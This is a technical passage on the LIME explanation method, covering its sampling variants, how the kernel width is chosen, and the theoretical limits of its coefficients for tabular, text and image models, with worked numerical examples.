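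ALIME, a variant of LIME, still uses artificial samples but measures distance differently. It trains an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each record into a short code and reconstructs the record from it. The code is meant to capture the main patterns in the data. ALIME draws a large pool of random samples once, in advance. To explain an instance, it takes the samples whose codes are nearest to the instance's code and gives the closest ones the most weight. The autoencoder does not create the samples, so the pool can still contain impossible records.

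Shankaranarayana and Runje compared ALIME with LIME on three medical datasets, using a small neural network as the black box. On all three, ALIME had a higher R², a smaller error at the instance being explained and less variation in its coefficients over ten runs. They measured variation on only one randomly chosen instance per dataset, and they call for a more thorough analysis.

MeLIME changes the samples themselves. Botari, Hvilshøj and colleagues (2020), in *MeLIME*, offer four generators for different kinds of data:

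- For a small table, MeLIME picks a random training row from the instance's neighbourhood and adds a little noise to it.
- For a table with many columns, it first compresses the rows with principal component analysis, which finds the few directions in which the data vary most, and adds the noise there.
- For images, it uses a variational autoencoder, a type of autoencoder that can generate new examples. MeLIME slightly changes the instance's code and decodes the result into a new image.
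- For texts, it replaces a word with one that appears in similar contexts.

Sampling near the data can change which feature an explanation ranks as more important. Botari and colleagues trained a neural network to take a point's two coordinates and predict how far along a spiral it lies, then compared explanations at the point (0, 8). The curve is almost horizontal there, so moving along it changes mainly the first coordinate. LIME gave the second coordinate high importance. Many of its samples fell in the gaps between the spiral's arms, where there was no training data. MeLIME kept its samples near the curve and gave the first coordinate more importance, with the correct sign. For a flower from the Iris dataset, LIME's surrogate differed from the black box's output by about 0.12, and MeLIME's by at most 0.04. These individual cases do not establish how often MeLIME does better.

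Generated samples are not always realistic either. Given a film review that praised "elegant technology for the masses", the text generator produced "elegant technology for touching masses". The sentiment model's probability of a positive review rose from 0.710 to 0.823. Botari and colleagues reasonably take this as a sign that the model deserves less trust, but their evidence is a phrase hardly anyone would write.

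GMM-LIME represents the training data as a mixture of normal distributions, one for each cluster. It finds the cluster containing the instance being explained and draws samples from that cluster's distribution (*Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, 2026). If the distribution includes the correlations between columns, a sample with a low age will usually also have little work experience. But a normal distribution describes many clusters only roughly, and it can produce negative ages or other impossible values.

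CALIME tries to preserve the causes behind such correlations. It infers from a reference dataset which columns influence which others, and generates samples that respect these relations. If age influences experience, a change in age should come with a corresponding change in experience. In tests by Khadka and colleagues, CALIME's R² was between 0.75 and 0.91 on the breast cancer and mushroom data, where LIME's was between 0.24 and 0.59, but it was below LIME's for all three networks on the credit and adult income data. Its lists of important features also changed far more than LIME's when the instance changed slightly. Inferring causes from data alone is difficult, and an error affects every sample. This inference also accounts for much of CALIME's running time, which is nearly a minute per explanation.

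MPS-LIME applies a similar idea to images. LIME chooses at random whether to keep each superpixel, so the ones it keeps are scattered across the picture, although neighbouring superpixels often belong to the same object. According to the 2025 survey by Knab and colleagues, MPS-LIME links neighbouring superpixels in a graph and builds its samples from cliques, which are groups in which every superpixel is linked to every other. A dog's eye and the fur around it can then stay together in a sample, but the rest of the picture is still filled with artificial colours.

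### The dispute over realistic samples

In the spiral test, Botari and colleagues judged the explanations by the geometry of the curve. LIME's answer may still have been a fair description of the network, which has to produce an output even for points in the gaps between the spiral's arms. Researchers disagree about whether an explanation should include such behaviour.

The main argument for using realistic samples is that training does not ensure that a model behaves sensibly on inputs unlike its training data. Ademi and colleagues argue that explanations based on unrealistic samples can reflect undefined or irrelevant behaviour, and their LIME variant, POMELO, generates realistic versions of the whole input. One example of such behaviour is the classifier that labelled greyed-out photographs as jigsaw puzzles. Two models that make the same predictions on every input that will ever occur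 could still receive different explanations because their predictions differ on impossible inputs.

The argument for unrealistic samples is that they can separate features that always occur together. Garreau and von Luxburg prove that default tabular LIME gives a coefficient of zero, apart from random error, to any column the model ignores. This is because LIME draws the columns independently, so an unused column carries no information about the ones the model uses. An auditor who wants to know whether a model uses sex, or only something correlated with it, needs a guarantee of this kind.

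Suppose three models use two facts about a customer, whether they are over 65 and whether they draw a pension, to predict whether they will buy a rail pass. In the data, everyone over 65 draws a pension and nobody else does. All three models output 0.9 for customers with both properties and 0.1 for customers with neither, so they agree on every customer in the data. They differ only on the two combinations that never occur there, people over 65 without a pension and younger people with one.

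| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output: over 65, no pension | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Output: 65 or under, pension | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| Coefficients from all four combinations (age, pension) | 0.8, 0 | 0, 0.8 | 0.9, −0.1 |
| Coefficients from real combinations only (age, pension) | 0.4, 0.4 | 0.4, 0.4 | 0.4, 0.4 |

Model A uses only age and Model B uses only the pension. When the test inputs include all four combinations in equal numbers, the surrogate correctly identifies which feature each model uses. With only the two real combinations, any pair of coefficients that adds up to 0.8 fits perfectly, and LIME's ridge penalty splits the total evenly, so half of the credit goes to a feature the model ignores. This could matter in practice, because if the pension age rose to 67, the two models would start to give different predictions for real customers.

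Model C illustrates the opposite problem. Its explanation based on all four combinations counts the pension as evidence against buying a pass. This accurately describes the model's outputs, but it depends entirely on outputs for combinations that no real customer has. Retraining the same network from a different random starting point could change those outputs, and with them the sign of the coefficient, without changing the prediction for any real customer.

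When all four combinations count equally, the age and pension coefficients add up to the difference between the outputs for the two real combinations, 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The age coefficient minus the pension coefficient equals the difference between the outputs for the two impossible combinations. The disagreement therefore comes from the impossible combinations, which alone determine how the total of 0.8 is divided between the two features.

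Realistic samples can mislead even without a perfect correlation. Suppose a model estimates credit risk as 0.1, 0.2 or 0.5 for people with zero, one or two past defaults, and ignores whether a debt collector has contacted them. In the data, debt collectors have contacted everyone with two defaults and nobody else. A linear surrogate that treats the number of defaults as a numeric feature fits all the real records exactly, with coefficients of 0.1 for each default and 0.2 for debt collector contact. R² is 1, which gives no sign that the model ignores contact. The surrogate gives contact a coefficient because risk rises faster from one default to two than from zero to one, which a straight line in defaults alone cannot fit. If the samples combine the two features freely, the coefficient for contact falls to zero and the coefficient for each default rises to 0.2.

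When two features are this closely linked, a user can also treat them as a single part, as Sokol and Flach suggest for words that belong together. In the rail pass example, a combined part for age and pension gets a coefficient of 0.8 for all three models, and LIME never queries a model about an impossible customer. But the explanation no longer shows which of the two features the model uses.

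## Setting the kernel width

The kernel width sets how fast a sample's weight falls with distance from the instance being explained. Because many of LIME's samples lie far from that instance, the width largely determines how local the explanation is.

### The default weights

For a table with binned columns, Garreau and von Luxburg give the weight as

π(z) = exp(−k / (2ν²))

where k is the number of columns in which the sample falls into a different bin from the instance, and ν is the kernel width. They state the default as ν² = 0.75d for d columns. A sample that shares no bin with the instance then has a weight of exp(−2/3), or about 0.51, so the least similar sample possible still counts half as much as a perfect match.

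For text and images, LIME uses the cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two vectors. If a sample lacks a share t of the parts, its cosine distance from the intact instance is 1 − √(1 − t), and its weight is

π(z) = exp(−(1 − √(1 − t))² / (2ν²))

with a default ν of 0.25. These weights fall much faster.

| Share of parts removed or changed | Weight, binned table | Weight, text or image |
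|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| 50% | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| 75% | 0.61 | 0.14 |
| 90% | 0.55 | 0.02 |
| 100% | 0.51 | 0.0003 |

In a long text, samples that keep at least half of the words carry about four fifths of the total weight. In a table with ten columns, the kernel raises the share of samples that match the instance in any given column only from 25% to 26%.

Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025), in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, give the tabular default as ν = ¾√d, the value the package uses. This width makes ν² equal to 0.5625d and lowers the smallest possible weight to exp(−8/9), or about 0.41. They still consider it too large to be truly local.

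A kernel width is hard to interpret without the formula that uses it. The text version of the package multiplies the cosine distance by 100, so its default width appears in the code as 25. The R version of LIME uses a width of √d for tabular data. *The metric-aware kernel-width choice for LIME* (Barrera-Vicent, Paluzo-Hidalgo and Gutiérrez-Naranjo) looks for widths that allow a fair comparison between distance measures, since the same width can define a small neighbourhood under one measure and a large one under another.

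### How the width changes the answer

In the "not bad film" example, all eight subsets had equal weight. A narrower kernel might instead divide a sample's weight by nine for each word removed. This is equivalent to drawing samples that keep each word with a probability of 0.9. *GLIME* uses this equivalence to replace LIME's weights altogether.

| Weighting | "not" | "bad" | Surrogate's output for the review | R² |
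|---|---|---|---|---|
| All samples equal | +0.35 | +0.05 | 0.625 | 0.51 |
| Divided by nine per removed word | +0.63 | +0.33 | 0.793 | 0.92 |

The model's output for the review is 0.8, so the narrower kernel fits better there. Both pairs of coefficients are correct, but the narrow kernel's pair describes the model's behavior on the review with an occasional word missing, while the equal-weight pair describes its behavior on all the fragments that the review's words can form. The coefficient of "bad" averages the word's effect with "not" (+0.4) and without it (−0.3), weighted by how often "not" is present. This gives 0.9 × 0.4 − 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.33 under the narrow kernel and 0.5 × 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.05 under equal weights.

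The same calculation shows that the coefficient of "bad" would become negative, counting against a positive review, if "not" were present in fewer than three sevenths of the samples. LIME's text sampler removes two of the three words on average, and with the samples weighted equally, the fit gave "bad" a coefficient of −0.07.

Changing the kernel width can reverse the sign of a LIME coefficient, and researchers have observed this in trained models. Garreau and von Luxburg ran LIME 100 times at each of many widths to explain one prediction from a model trained on wine data. The coefficient of the third feature was negative at some widths and positive at others. Mardaoui and Garreau found the same for the word "came" in a text. The word counted against the prediction at a width of about 0.1 and in favour of it above 0.2; the default is 0.25. A user who sees only the chart for the default width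 cannot tell that the sign depends on this setting.

At large widths the coefficients settle because every sample's weight approaches 1, so widening the kernel further changes nothing. At very small widths they shrink to zero, which Visani, Bagli and Chesani (2020), in *OptiLIME*, attribute to the ridge penalty. When almost every sample has a tiny weight, errors on those samples add almost nothing to the loss, so tiny coefficients can minimise the sum of the weighted error and the penalty. The paper recommends dropping the penalty because it is meant for noisy data and the black box's outputs contain no noise.

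Garreau and von Luxburg state the zero limit for a regression without a penalty, but in the review example, with all eight subsets and no penalty, the coefficients approach 0.7 for "not" and 0.4 for "bad" as the kernel narrows. These values are how much the model's output drops when each word is deleted on its own. A very narrow kernel is still a problem in practice, because a random sampler may produce hardly any samples that close to the instance. *s-LIME* (2022) also reports that LIME's surrogate can degenerate as the width approaches zero, which suggests that a more local explanation is not always more accurate.

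Garreau and von Luxburg therefore advise using large widths for tabular data and consider the default satisfactory. Large widths avoid the unreliable region but make the explanation less local. Mardaoui and Garreau are less satisfied with the default for text, but know of no principled way to choose a better one.

Kopper's *LIME and Neighborhood* shows that a wide kernel can give a local slope the wrong sign. Kopper trained a random forest on data in which one feature had a wave-like effect on the output. At one point on the wave, the local slope was about −4.5, and LIME recovered it with a kernel width of 0.08. With a width of 2, LIME returned an average slope of +0.64, reflecting the wave's overall trend.

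In another test, one feature had a true slope of 5 below a threshold and 0 above it. LIME recovered the correct local slope only at widths between roughly 0.1 and 0.7. Wider kernels returned roughly the average of the two slopes, and narrower ones gave results that varied greatly over 100 runs. The usable range shrank when the slope changed twice. When the black box was linear, all but very small widths worked.

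Kopper suggests using the smallest width at which the coefficients are stable. He could check this rule because he had simulated the data and knew the true slopes. For a real black box, the user can observe only whether the coefficients are stable.

### OptiLIME

Visani and colleagues search for a kernel width that balances this trade-off between fit and stability. They argue that widening the kernel lowers R², because a straight line approximates a curve less well over a longer stretch. A wider kernel also makes repeated runs agree more, because regression estimates a slope more precisely from widely spread points. Weights that fall too steeply with distance make LIME more sensitive to sampling noise, although Ribeiro and colleagues had expected the weights to make it fairly robust.

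In OptiLIME the user picks a target R², and the program looks for the largest width that still reaches it. The score of a width is

- R², if R² is at or below the target
- 2 × target − R², if R² is above the target

The score is highest where R² equals the target. With a target of 0.9, a width that yields an R² of 0.97 scores 0.83, because a wider kernel would be more stable and still fit well enough. R² varies a little from run to run, so OptiLIME searches for the best width with Bayesian optimisation, which works with noisy scores and uses earlier results to choose the next width to try.

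Visani and colleagues confirmed the expected pattern on a toy dataset with one feature and 20 data points. They then applied OptiLIME to a model, trained on data from 14,407 people, that uses 79 features to predict the risk of death over 20 years. With a target of 0.9, they explained the predictions for two people. One more year of age added 3.56 points to the predicted risk for the 65-year-old and 0.79 points for the 49-year-old. The search took about two minutes per person.

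OptiLIME chose a narrower kernel for the 49-year-old, and that explanation was less stable. The model was probably less linear around this person, so the surrogate could reach the target R² only in a smaller neighbourhood. The two age effects are also harder to compare because they are averages over neighbourhoods of different sizes. The argument that R² falls steadily with width assumes a smooth black box, but the model in this case study consists of decision trees, whose outputs change in steps.

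The main difficulty with OptiLIME is setting the target R². Visani and colleagues call 0.9 reasonable but do not derive it. The user chooses an R² instead of a kernel width, which is easier to understand but just as much up to the user.

### AutoLIME

In December 2025, Porcari, Breschi and Formentin, in *AutoLIME and PWA-LIME*, criticised the fixed target as too rigid and proposed a method without one. AutoLIME solves two nested problems. The inner one is ordinary LIME: for a given width, find the surrogate with the smallest weighted squared error. The outer one compares the surrogates for different widths and picks the one with the lowest total

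Σ H(eᵢ / s)

where eᵢ is the surrogate's error on sample i and s is the root mean square of all the errors. (The full method handles several outputs at once.) H is the Huber loss, which equals e²/2 for errors up to a limit δ and δ(|e| − δ/2) for larger ones, so that large errors count less than they would if squared.

Dividing by s makes the sum of the squared scaled errors the same for every width, so the outer problem rewards surrogates that are nearly exact on most samples and far off on a few, rather than small errors as such. Take ten samples and δ = 1. If all ten scaled errors have size 1, the total loss is 5. If nine are zero and the tenth is √10, the total loss is about 2.7, so AutoLIME ranks the second surrogate higher.

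Porcari and colleagues tested AutoLIME on a neural network that predicts the motion of a motor-driven disc with an off-centre weight. A larger value of their width parameter, κ, means a narrower kernel, and they used κ = 1 as the baseline. At an angle where the network is almost linear, AutoLIME set κ to 0.256, giving a wider kernel than the baseline. At an angle where the network's output curves strongly, it set κ to 3.377, giving a narrower one.

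Both choices go in the sensible direction, but two instances are little evidence. The samples for the curved region also had twice the spread of the others, which by itself could call for a narrower kernel. Porcari and colleagues describe the results as preliminary, and they infer from the wider kernel that stability is better at the first angle, without measuring stability over repeated runs. The outer problem also weights every sample equally, so its solution depends on the distribution the user samples from.

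### LEMON

Collaris, Gajane and colleagues, in *LEMON* (2023), leave the width to the user and change the sampling to match it. Instead of weighting samples from across the data, LEMON draws every sample from within a set radius R of the instance. It picks a random direction, then a distance r, and moves that far from the instance. The probability that the distance is at most r is

F(r) = ∫₀ʳ K(s) s^(d−1) ds / ∫₀ᴿ K(s) s^(d−1) ds

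where K is the kernel. The factor s^(d−1) is there because a shell of points at a greater distance has more room in it. A Gaussian kernel never quite reaches zero, so LEMON sets R large enough to contain nearly all of its mass. The samples then need no weights.

Shrestha and colleagues compared LEMON with LIME on five datasets, using three types of black box and six kernel widths. They drew 50,000 test points around each instance and measured the root mean square error (RMSE) between the surrogate and the black box. LEMON's error was 47% lower on average. The errors for a random forest trained on wine data with 13 columns were as follows:

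| Kernel width | RMSE, LIME | RMSE, LEMON |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.041 | 0.018 |
| 0.3 | 0.118 | 0.051 |
| 0.5 | 0.185 | 0.082 |
| 1.0 | 0.156 | 0.120 |
| 2.7 (LIME's default) | 0.376 | 0.124 |
| 4.0 | 0.545 | 0.120 |

The gain also varies between models. In the tests by Collaris and colleagues, LEMON reduced the error from 0.367 to 0.065 for a random forest on breast cancer data at LIME's default width, but only from 0.067 to 0.063 for a neural network on diabetes data at a width of 1.

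The large gaps between LIME and LEMON at wide settings are partly due to how the test was designed. When binning is off and LIME draws each column from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a kernel width of 2.7 gives weighted samples with a standard deviation of 0.94, centred only 12% of the way from the column's mean to the instance. LEMON's samples are centred on the instance with a standard deviation of about 2.7, so they spread far beyond the data. The test points follow LEMON's distribution, so LIME is tested in places it barely sampled. At a width of 0.1, both methods describe nearly the same small neighbourhood. LEMON's advantage there is more convincing because it comes from having enough samples close to the instance.

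### Which neighbourhood matters

None of these methods can determine which neighbourhood a user should care about. LEMON needs a width, OptiLIME needs a target R², and AutoLIME needs a sampling distribution and δ. OptiLIME and AutoLIME look for a neighbourhood that a linear surrogate can describe well, which may not be the one the user has in mind. *Is this the Right Neighborhood?* (2022) points out that even a stable explanation can misrepresent the model's behaviour around the input. According to *Green LIME* (2025), specifying a reasonable width is difficult, if not impossible, when the shape of the black box's decision surface is unclear.

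The purpose of the explanation can narrow the choice of kernel width. A loan applicant who could earn 1,000 more next year needs to know how the model responds to small changes in income. A bank that wants to know why this applicant received a different decision from someone with half the income needs a much wider neighbourhood. The user still has to translate a range of incomes into a kernel width. With LIME's default bins this may be impossible, because a change of 1,000 often stays within one bin.

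Users can at least check whether the kernel width affects the conclusion by plotting each coefficient against the width, as Garreau and von Luxburg did for the wine data. With LIME, this requires no further queries to the black box, because changing the width changes only the weights of the samples.

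## What LIME's coefficients converge to

As LIME draws more samples, its coefficients vary less between runs, and each converges to a fixed number. Damien Garreau, Ulrike von Luxburg and Dina Mardaoui derived formulas for these numbers in four papers from 2020 and 2021. The formulas let researchers test LIME on models simple enough that a good explanation is already known, such as a linear model or a small decision tree. Garreau and von Luxburg ask why anyone should trust a method on a deep network if it cannot explain a linear model.

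### Why the coefficients settle

Without a penalty, LIME's surrogate solves a weighted least-squares problem, which has an exact solution:

β̂ = (ZᵀWZ)⁻¹ ZᵀWy

Each row of the matrix Z is a one, for the intercept, followed by the vector z for one perturbed sample. W is the diagonal matrix of the samples' weights, y is the vector of the black box's outputs, and β̂ contains the intercept and the coefficients.

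Dividing ZᵀWZ and ZᵀWy by the number of samples turns their entries into averages. The first matrix then records how often each part, and each pair of parts, is present in the weighted samples. The second records the weighted average of the output, both alone and multiplied by each part's presence (1 or 0). LIME draws its samples independently, so by the law of large numbers these averages approach fixed values, and so do the coefficients. The proofs for tables, text and images all use this argument. Inverting the first matrix by hand is laborious, but the three researchers found an explicit inverse for each type of data.

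The first matrix depends only on the sampler and the kernel. The black box enters the formula only through y, so each coefficient is a weighted sum of its outputs. *GRALIS* (2026), which describes several explanation methods in a common form, shows that this also holds for the ridge regression LIME uses by default.

The proofs assume that the black box's outputs are bounded, which is always true of probabilities. They also assume no ridge penalty and no feature selection. For tabular data, all columns must be numeric, and the instance must lie within the range the bins cover.

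Leaving out the penalty makes little difference at the default settings, although Garreau and von Luxburg found that raising its constant from 1 to 1,000 clearly shrank the coefficients. Leaving out feature selection is a larger departure from normal use, because the package selects features by default. This omission does limited harm for tables, because LIME draws the columns independently and its default weight is a product of one factor per column. In the limit, dropping one column therefore leaves the other coefficients unchanged. In text samples, the presence of one word is correlated with the presence of the others, so dropping a word can change every remaining coefficient.

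### Tables: one bin against the others

For a table with p bins per column and a very wide kernel, the coefficient of column j approaches

p/(p − 1) · [ mean output with column j in the instance's bin − overall mean output ]

Both means cover LIME's samples, in which the other columns vary freely. The overall mean includes the instance's own bin, and the factor p/(p − 1) exactly corrects for that. The coefficient is therefore the average output in the instance's bin minus the average output in the other bins. In the lending example, where the four age bins averaged 0.9, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the 45-year-old applicant's coefficient is 4/3 × (0.5 − 0.6), again about −0.13. With a narrower kernel, the coefficient is still the difference between the two averages, but both are weighted.

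As a consequence, if a model is the sum of two others, its LIME coefficients are the sums of theirs. A random forest averages its trees' outputs, so its LIME coefficients are the averages of the trees' coefficients. A logistic regression does not split up by feature in this way, because it adds the features' effects on the log-odds, while LIME explains the probability.

Small changes to a model's outputs also have small effects on the coefficients. Each coefficient is a difference between two averages of the outputs, so if the outputs of two models never differ by more than 0.01, their coefficients can't differ by more than 0.02 in the limit.

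The guarantee of a zero coefficient for an ignored column does not extend to columns that the model ignores only near the instance. Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, consider a model that switches between two formulas:

- a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ when x₆ is negative
- a₃x₃ + a₄x₄ when x₆ is positive

For an instance with a negative x₆, only x₁ and x₂ affect the output unless x₆ changes sign. If the median of x₆ is zero, about half of LIME's samples have a positive x₆ whatever the instance, so x₃ gets nearly half the coefficient it would have if the second formula applied everywhere. At the default width, x₁ gets only slightly more than half of its full coefficient. Amoukou and Brunel prove that Shapley values have the same problem, which occurs even with exact calculations and independent features. Their alternative, R-LOCO, groups instances for which the same features matter and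 measures importance within each group.

The formula also implies that all instances in the same box, meaning the same bin in every column, get the same explanation, because it doesn't use their exact values. Garreau and von Luxburg checked this with a model trained on wine data. They explained one wine, then another drawn at random from the same box, and the explanations differed only by sampling noise.

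In the lending example, applicants aged 43 and 57 both get a coefficient of −0.13 for age, although the model gives the first a 0.9 probability of approval and the second 0.1. Applicants aged 41 and 43 both have an output of 0.9, but a bin edge at 42 separates them. The 41-year-old's coefficient is +0.40, because the output averages 0.9 in that bin and 0.5 across the other three. LIME therefore presents age as a strong reason for approval at 41 and a weak reason against it at 43. Using more bins makes each box smaller, and turning binning off removes the boxes.

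### How an important feature can get zero

For a linear model, the coefficient of a column is the model's weight for that column multiplied by a factor:

mean value in the instance's bin − average of the mean values in the other bins

The factor does not depend on the model or the kernel width. It can be zero, and then the column disappears from the explanation no matter how large its weight is.

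Suppose a column's values are spread evenly between −10 and 10, and the instance has the value 1. With four bins, the bin means are −7.5, −2.5, 2.5 and 7.5. The instance is in the third bin, and the means of the other three average −0.83, so the factor is 2.5 + 0.83 = 3.33. With five bins, the bin means are −8, −4, 0, 4 and 8. The instance is in the middle bin, whose mean is 0, and the means of the other four also average 0, so the factor is 0.

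The next table gives the factor for several values. It also gives the coefficient that Kernel SHAP would assign to a column with a weight of 1, which is the value minus the column's mean.

| Value of the feature | LIME, four bins | LIME, five bins | Kernel SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| −7 | −10 | −10 | −7 |
| −1 | −3.33 | 0 | −1 |
| 1 | 3.33 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 3.33 | 5 | 4 |
| 7 | 10 | 10 | 7 |

Garreau and von Luxburg confirmed the cancellation on a linear model with ten such columns. Changing from four bins to five moved all ten coefficients close to zero, in theory and in 100 runs of LIME. They object that the choice of bins should not remove a meaningful feature from the explanation.

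This can still happen with the default four bins when the data are skewed. Suppose the average incomes in the four quarters of a population are 10,000, 20,000, 40,000 and 90,000. For someone in the third quarter, the other three bins also average 40,000, so LIME gives income a coefficient of zero when explaining any linear model.

A zero in a LIME chart for tabular data can therefore mean that the model ignores the column or that the instance's bin is about average. The second meaning makes some sense, since an average income gives no reason to expect a higher or lower output than usual. Kernel SHAP also gives zero to a value exactly at the mean, but LIME does so for an entire bin, and the user can't tell from the chart which meaning applies.

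The sign of a coefficient reflects how the feature's current bin compares with the others, not whether raising the feature's value would raise the output. In the table above, a feature with a positive weight gets a negative coefficient when its value is −1 and LIME uses four bins.

In *Explaining the Explainer*, the first of the four papers, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) found that the kernel width can also make a feature's coefficient zero even though the model uses that feature. They analysed a simplified LIME that assumes normally distributed data and weights samples by their distance from the instance, whereas the package weights them by how many bins differ. For the model 10x₁ − 10x₂ with ten features, a kernel width of 1 gave coefficients of about 11.4 and −4.1, although the two features have equally steep slopes. At a width of 0.53, the second coefficient dropped to zero while the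 first did not. Because of such effects, Garreau and von Luxburg advise against reading much into the size of a coefficient. With the package's weights, the width cannot make the coefficient zero for a feature that a linear model uses, but it can still change the signs of coefficients when the model is not linear.

### Why the surrogate misses the instance

The same paper proves that more samples will not generally bring the surrogate's output at the instance closer to f(x). The error vanishes only if several terms happen to cancel. In 100 runs on the linear model, the error clustered around the non-zero value the theory predicts.

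For a linear model with LIME's default weights, the surrogate's output at the instance approaches the model's average output over the whole box formed by the instance's bins. Suppose a model adds up ten columns, each spread evenly between −10 and 10, and the instance has the value 1 in every column, so the model outputs 10. With four bins per column, the mean in each of the instance's bins is 2.5, so the surrogate's output approaches 25. Using a million samples would estimate that 25 more precisely, but it would not remove the error of 15.

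Kernel SHAP's infinite weights rule out this error. According to *GRALIS*, LIME's coefficients and intercept add up to the prediction only when the surrogate fits without error.

A method that must match the black box's prediction at the instance fits less well elsewhere. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) measures LIME's error at the instance, which it calls the anchoring gap, and compares LIME with an exact optimisation method on two families of 80 tasks. LIME often fitted the neighbourhood better, and its advantage was largest where its anchoring gap was largest (correlation 0.92). Where LIME nearly matched the instance, the advantage disappeared or became slightly negative. LIME's better average fit therefore comes largely from missing the prediction that the user asked about. The exact method took less than a tenth of a second on a small credit dataset but reached a two-minute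 time limit on larger problems.

### Distant boxes in tree models

A decision tree divides the data into rectangular regions and gives every point in a region the same output. LIME's explanation of a sum of models is the sum of their explanations, so we only need to work out its coefficients for a model that outputs 1 in a single region and 0 elsewhere.

Take two columns, each spread evenly between −10 and 10 and divided into four bins. The model outputs 1 when both values are above 5. With equally weighted samples, the coefficients are as follows:

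| Instance | Model's output | First column | Second column |
|---|---|---|---|
| (7, 7) | 1 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| (7, −7) | 0 | +0.25 | −0.08 |
| (−7, −7) | 0 | −0.08 | −0.08 |

The instance (7, −7) is far from the region, and the model's output is flat around it. The first column still gets the same coefficient as it does for the instance inside the region, because a quarter of the samples with a first value above 5 also have a second value above 5. The default weights separate the two coefficients only slightly, to about 0.23 and 0.32, because LIME counts how many bins differ and ignores how far apart they are. A sample in the neighbouring bin therefore gets the same weight as one at the other end of the column.

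Garreau and von Luxburg observed this artefact in a trained tree and in models built from Gaussian bumps. They suggest that a distance measure using more than the ones and zeros could reduce it. They also expect it to be less visible in tables with many columns, where an instance is less likely to line up with a distant region. But a shallow tree uses only a few columns to define each region. If two columns define the region and the weights are equal, the coefficient in the example stays at 0.25 however many unused columns the table has.

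### Words and TF-IDF

For text, Mardaoui and Garreau analyse models that read a document through TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency). The value of word j is

φ_j = m_j v_j / √(Σ m_k² v_k²), with v_j = ln[(N + 1)/(N_j + 1)] + 1

where m_j is the number of times the word occurs in the document, N is the number of documents in the collection, and N_j is the number that contain the word. The sum runs over all the words in the document. In a collection of 999 documents, v is 1 for a word that occurs in all of them and about 5.6 for a word that occurs in nine.

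If the model is linear in these values, with a weight λ_j for each word, LIME's coefficient is approximately

1.36 · λ_j · φ_j

A word with a weight of 2 and a TF-IDF value of 0.3 contributes 0.6 to the model's output, but its LIME coefficient is about 0.82, or about 1.36 times as large. The coefficient is larger because deleting words raises the values of the words that remain. When LIME keeps a word, the word's value averages about 1.22 times the original. When LIME also keeps a second given word, the average is about 1.15 times the original. The least-squares formula combines these averages as 3 × 1.22 − 2 × 1.15 = 1.36.

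The factor is the same for every word, so it does not affect the ranking of the words. The derivation assumes a very wide kernel and a document in which no single word dominates. Mardaoui and Garreau still found a close match in 100 runs at the default width on a document with 29 distinct words.

They also tested a small decision tree that outputs 1 if a review contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything". Writing z₁, z₂ and z₃ for the presence of the three words, the model is

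z₁ + (1 − z₁) z₂z₃ = z₁ + z₂z₃ − z₁z₂z₃

Additivity allows each product to be explained separately. In a long review with equally weighted samples, LIME gives a word a coefficient of 1 if its presence alone determines the output. If the output is 1 only when two words are both present, each gets 0.5, and with three words each gets 0.3. The coefficient of "food" is therefore about 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, and "about" and "everything" each get about 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. All other words get almost nothing. In runs on a real review with 35 distinct words, LIME also gave clearly larger coefficients to the three relevant words, and "food" had the largest.

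This result is sensible, but it does not describe what happens when a user deletes one word from the review. If all three words are present, removing any one of them leaves the output at 1. The coefficients come from samples that are missing many words, where "food" is more often decisive because it is enough on its own to make the output 1.

*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* extends the text analysis to a small neural network with one attention layer, which computes a weighted average of the words' vectors. Some researchers use these attention weights as an explanation. In one example, the attention weights ranked "popular" as the most important word, while LIME and the gradient-based methods did not. LIME also gave "questionable" a negative coefficient, whereas attention weights are never negative. The network is far simpler than a modern language model, which has many such layers.

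### Image regions and the effect of the sampler

For images, the limit at a large kernel width is

2 · [ mean output with the superpixel visible − overall mean output ]

LIME hides each superpixel half of the time, so in an unweighted regression over all subsets, a superpixel's coefficient equals the mean output with it visible minus the mean output with it hidden. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) identifies this coefficient as the Banzhaf value, a measure of voting power. The Banzhaf value is the average change in the output when a part joins a group of other parts, with every possible group counting equally. The coefficients of +0.35 and +0.05 for "not" and "bad" in the first worked example are Banzhaf values.

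LIME's default kernel has a finite width, so its coefficients only approximate Banzhaf values. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) compares the matrices that turn a model's outputs into coefficients. At the default widths, LIME's matrix can magnify a change in the outputs about as much as the matrix for Banzhaf values can.

The formula also gives the coefficient of 1/2^(p−1) for each of the p superpixels that share a shape. All p are visible in 1 of every 2^p samples, and in 1 of every 2^(p−1) of the samples where a particular one of them is visible. Twice the difference between these two fractions is 1/2^(p−1). Garreau and Mardaoui got values close to this in runs on handwritten digits.

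The same kind of model gets quite different coefficients from LIME's other samplers. Suppose a model outputs 1 if a certain set of parts are all present and 0 otherwise. With equally weighted samples, four bins per table column and a long text, each required part gets the following coefficient:

| Parts required | Text | Image | Table | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
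| 3 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.25 |

The differences come from how often the other required parts are present in the samples. Each table column matches the instance's bin in a quarter of samples, so three other columns all match in 1 of 64. A lending rule with four conditions can therefore produce four coefficients of about 0.02 for an applicant who meets all four and for whom the model outputs 1. A user could easily conclude that none of the four columns matters.

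Shapley values divide the full output of 1 equally among the required parts. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) places LIME and Kernel SHAP in one family of methods that differ in how they sample and weight altered inputs. It treats the choice of neighbourhood as a modelling assumption about which altered inputs should represent nearby alternatives. The size of a coefficient means little to a reader who doesn't know that assumption.

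### Links to gradient methods

The formula given earlier for a linear image model holds at any kernel width. Garreau and Mardaoui used this to connect LIME with integrated gradients, which requires access to the model's gradients.

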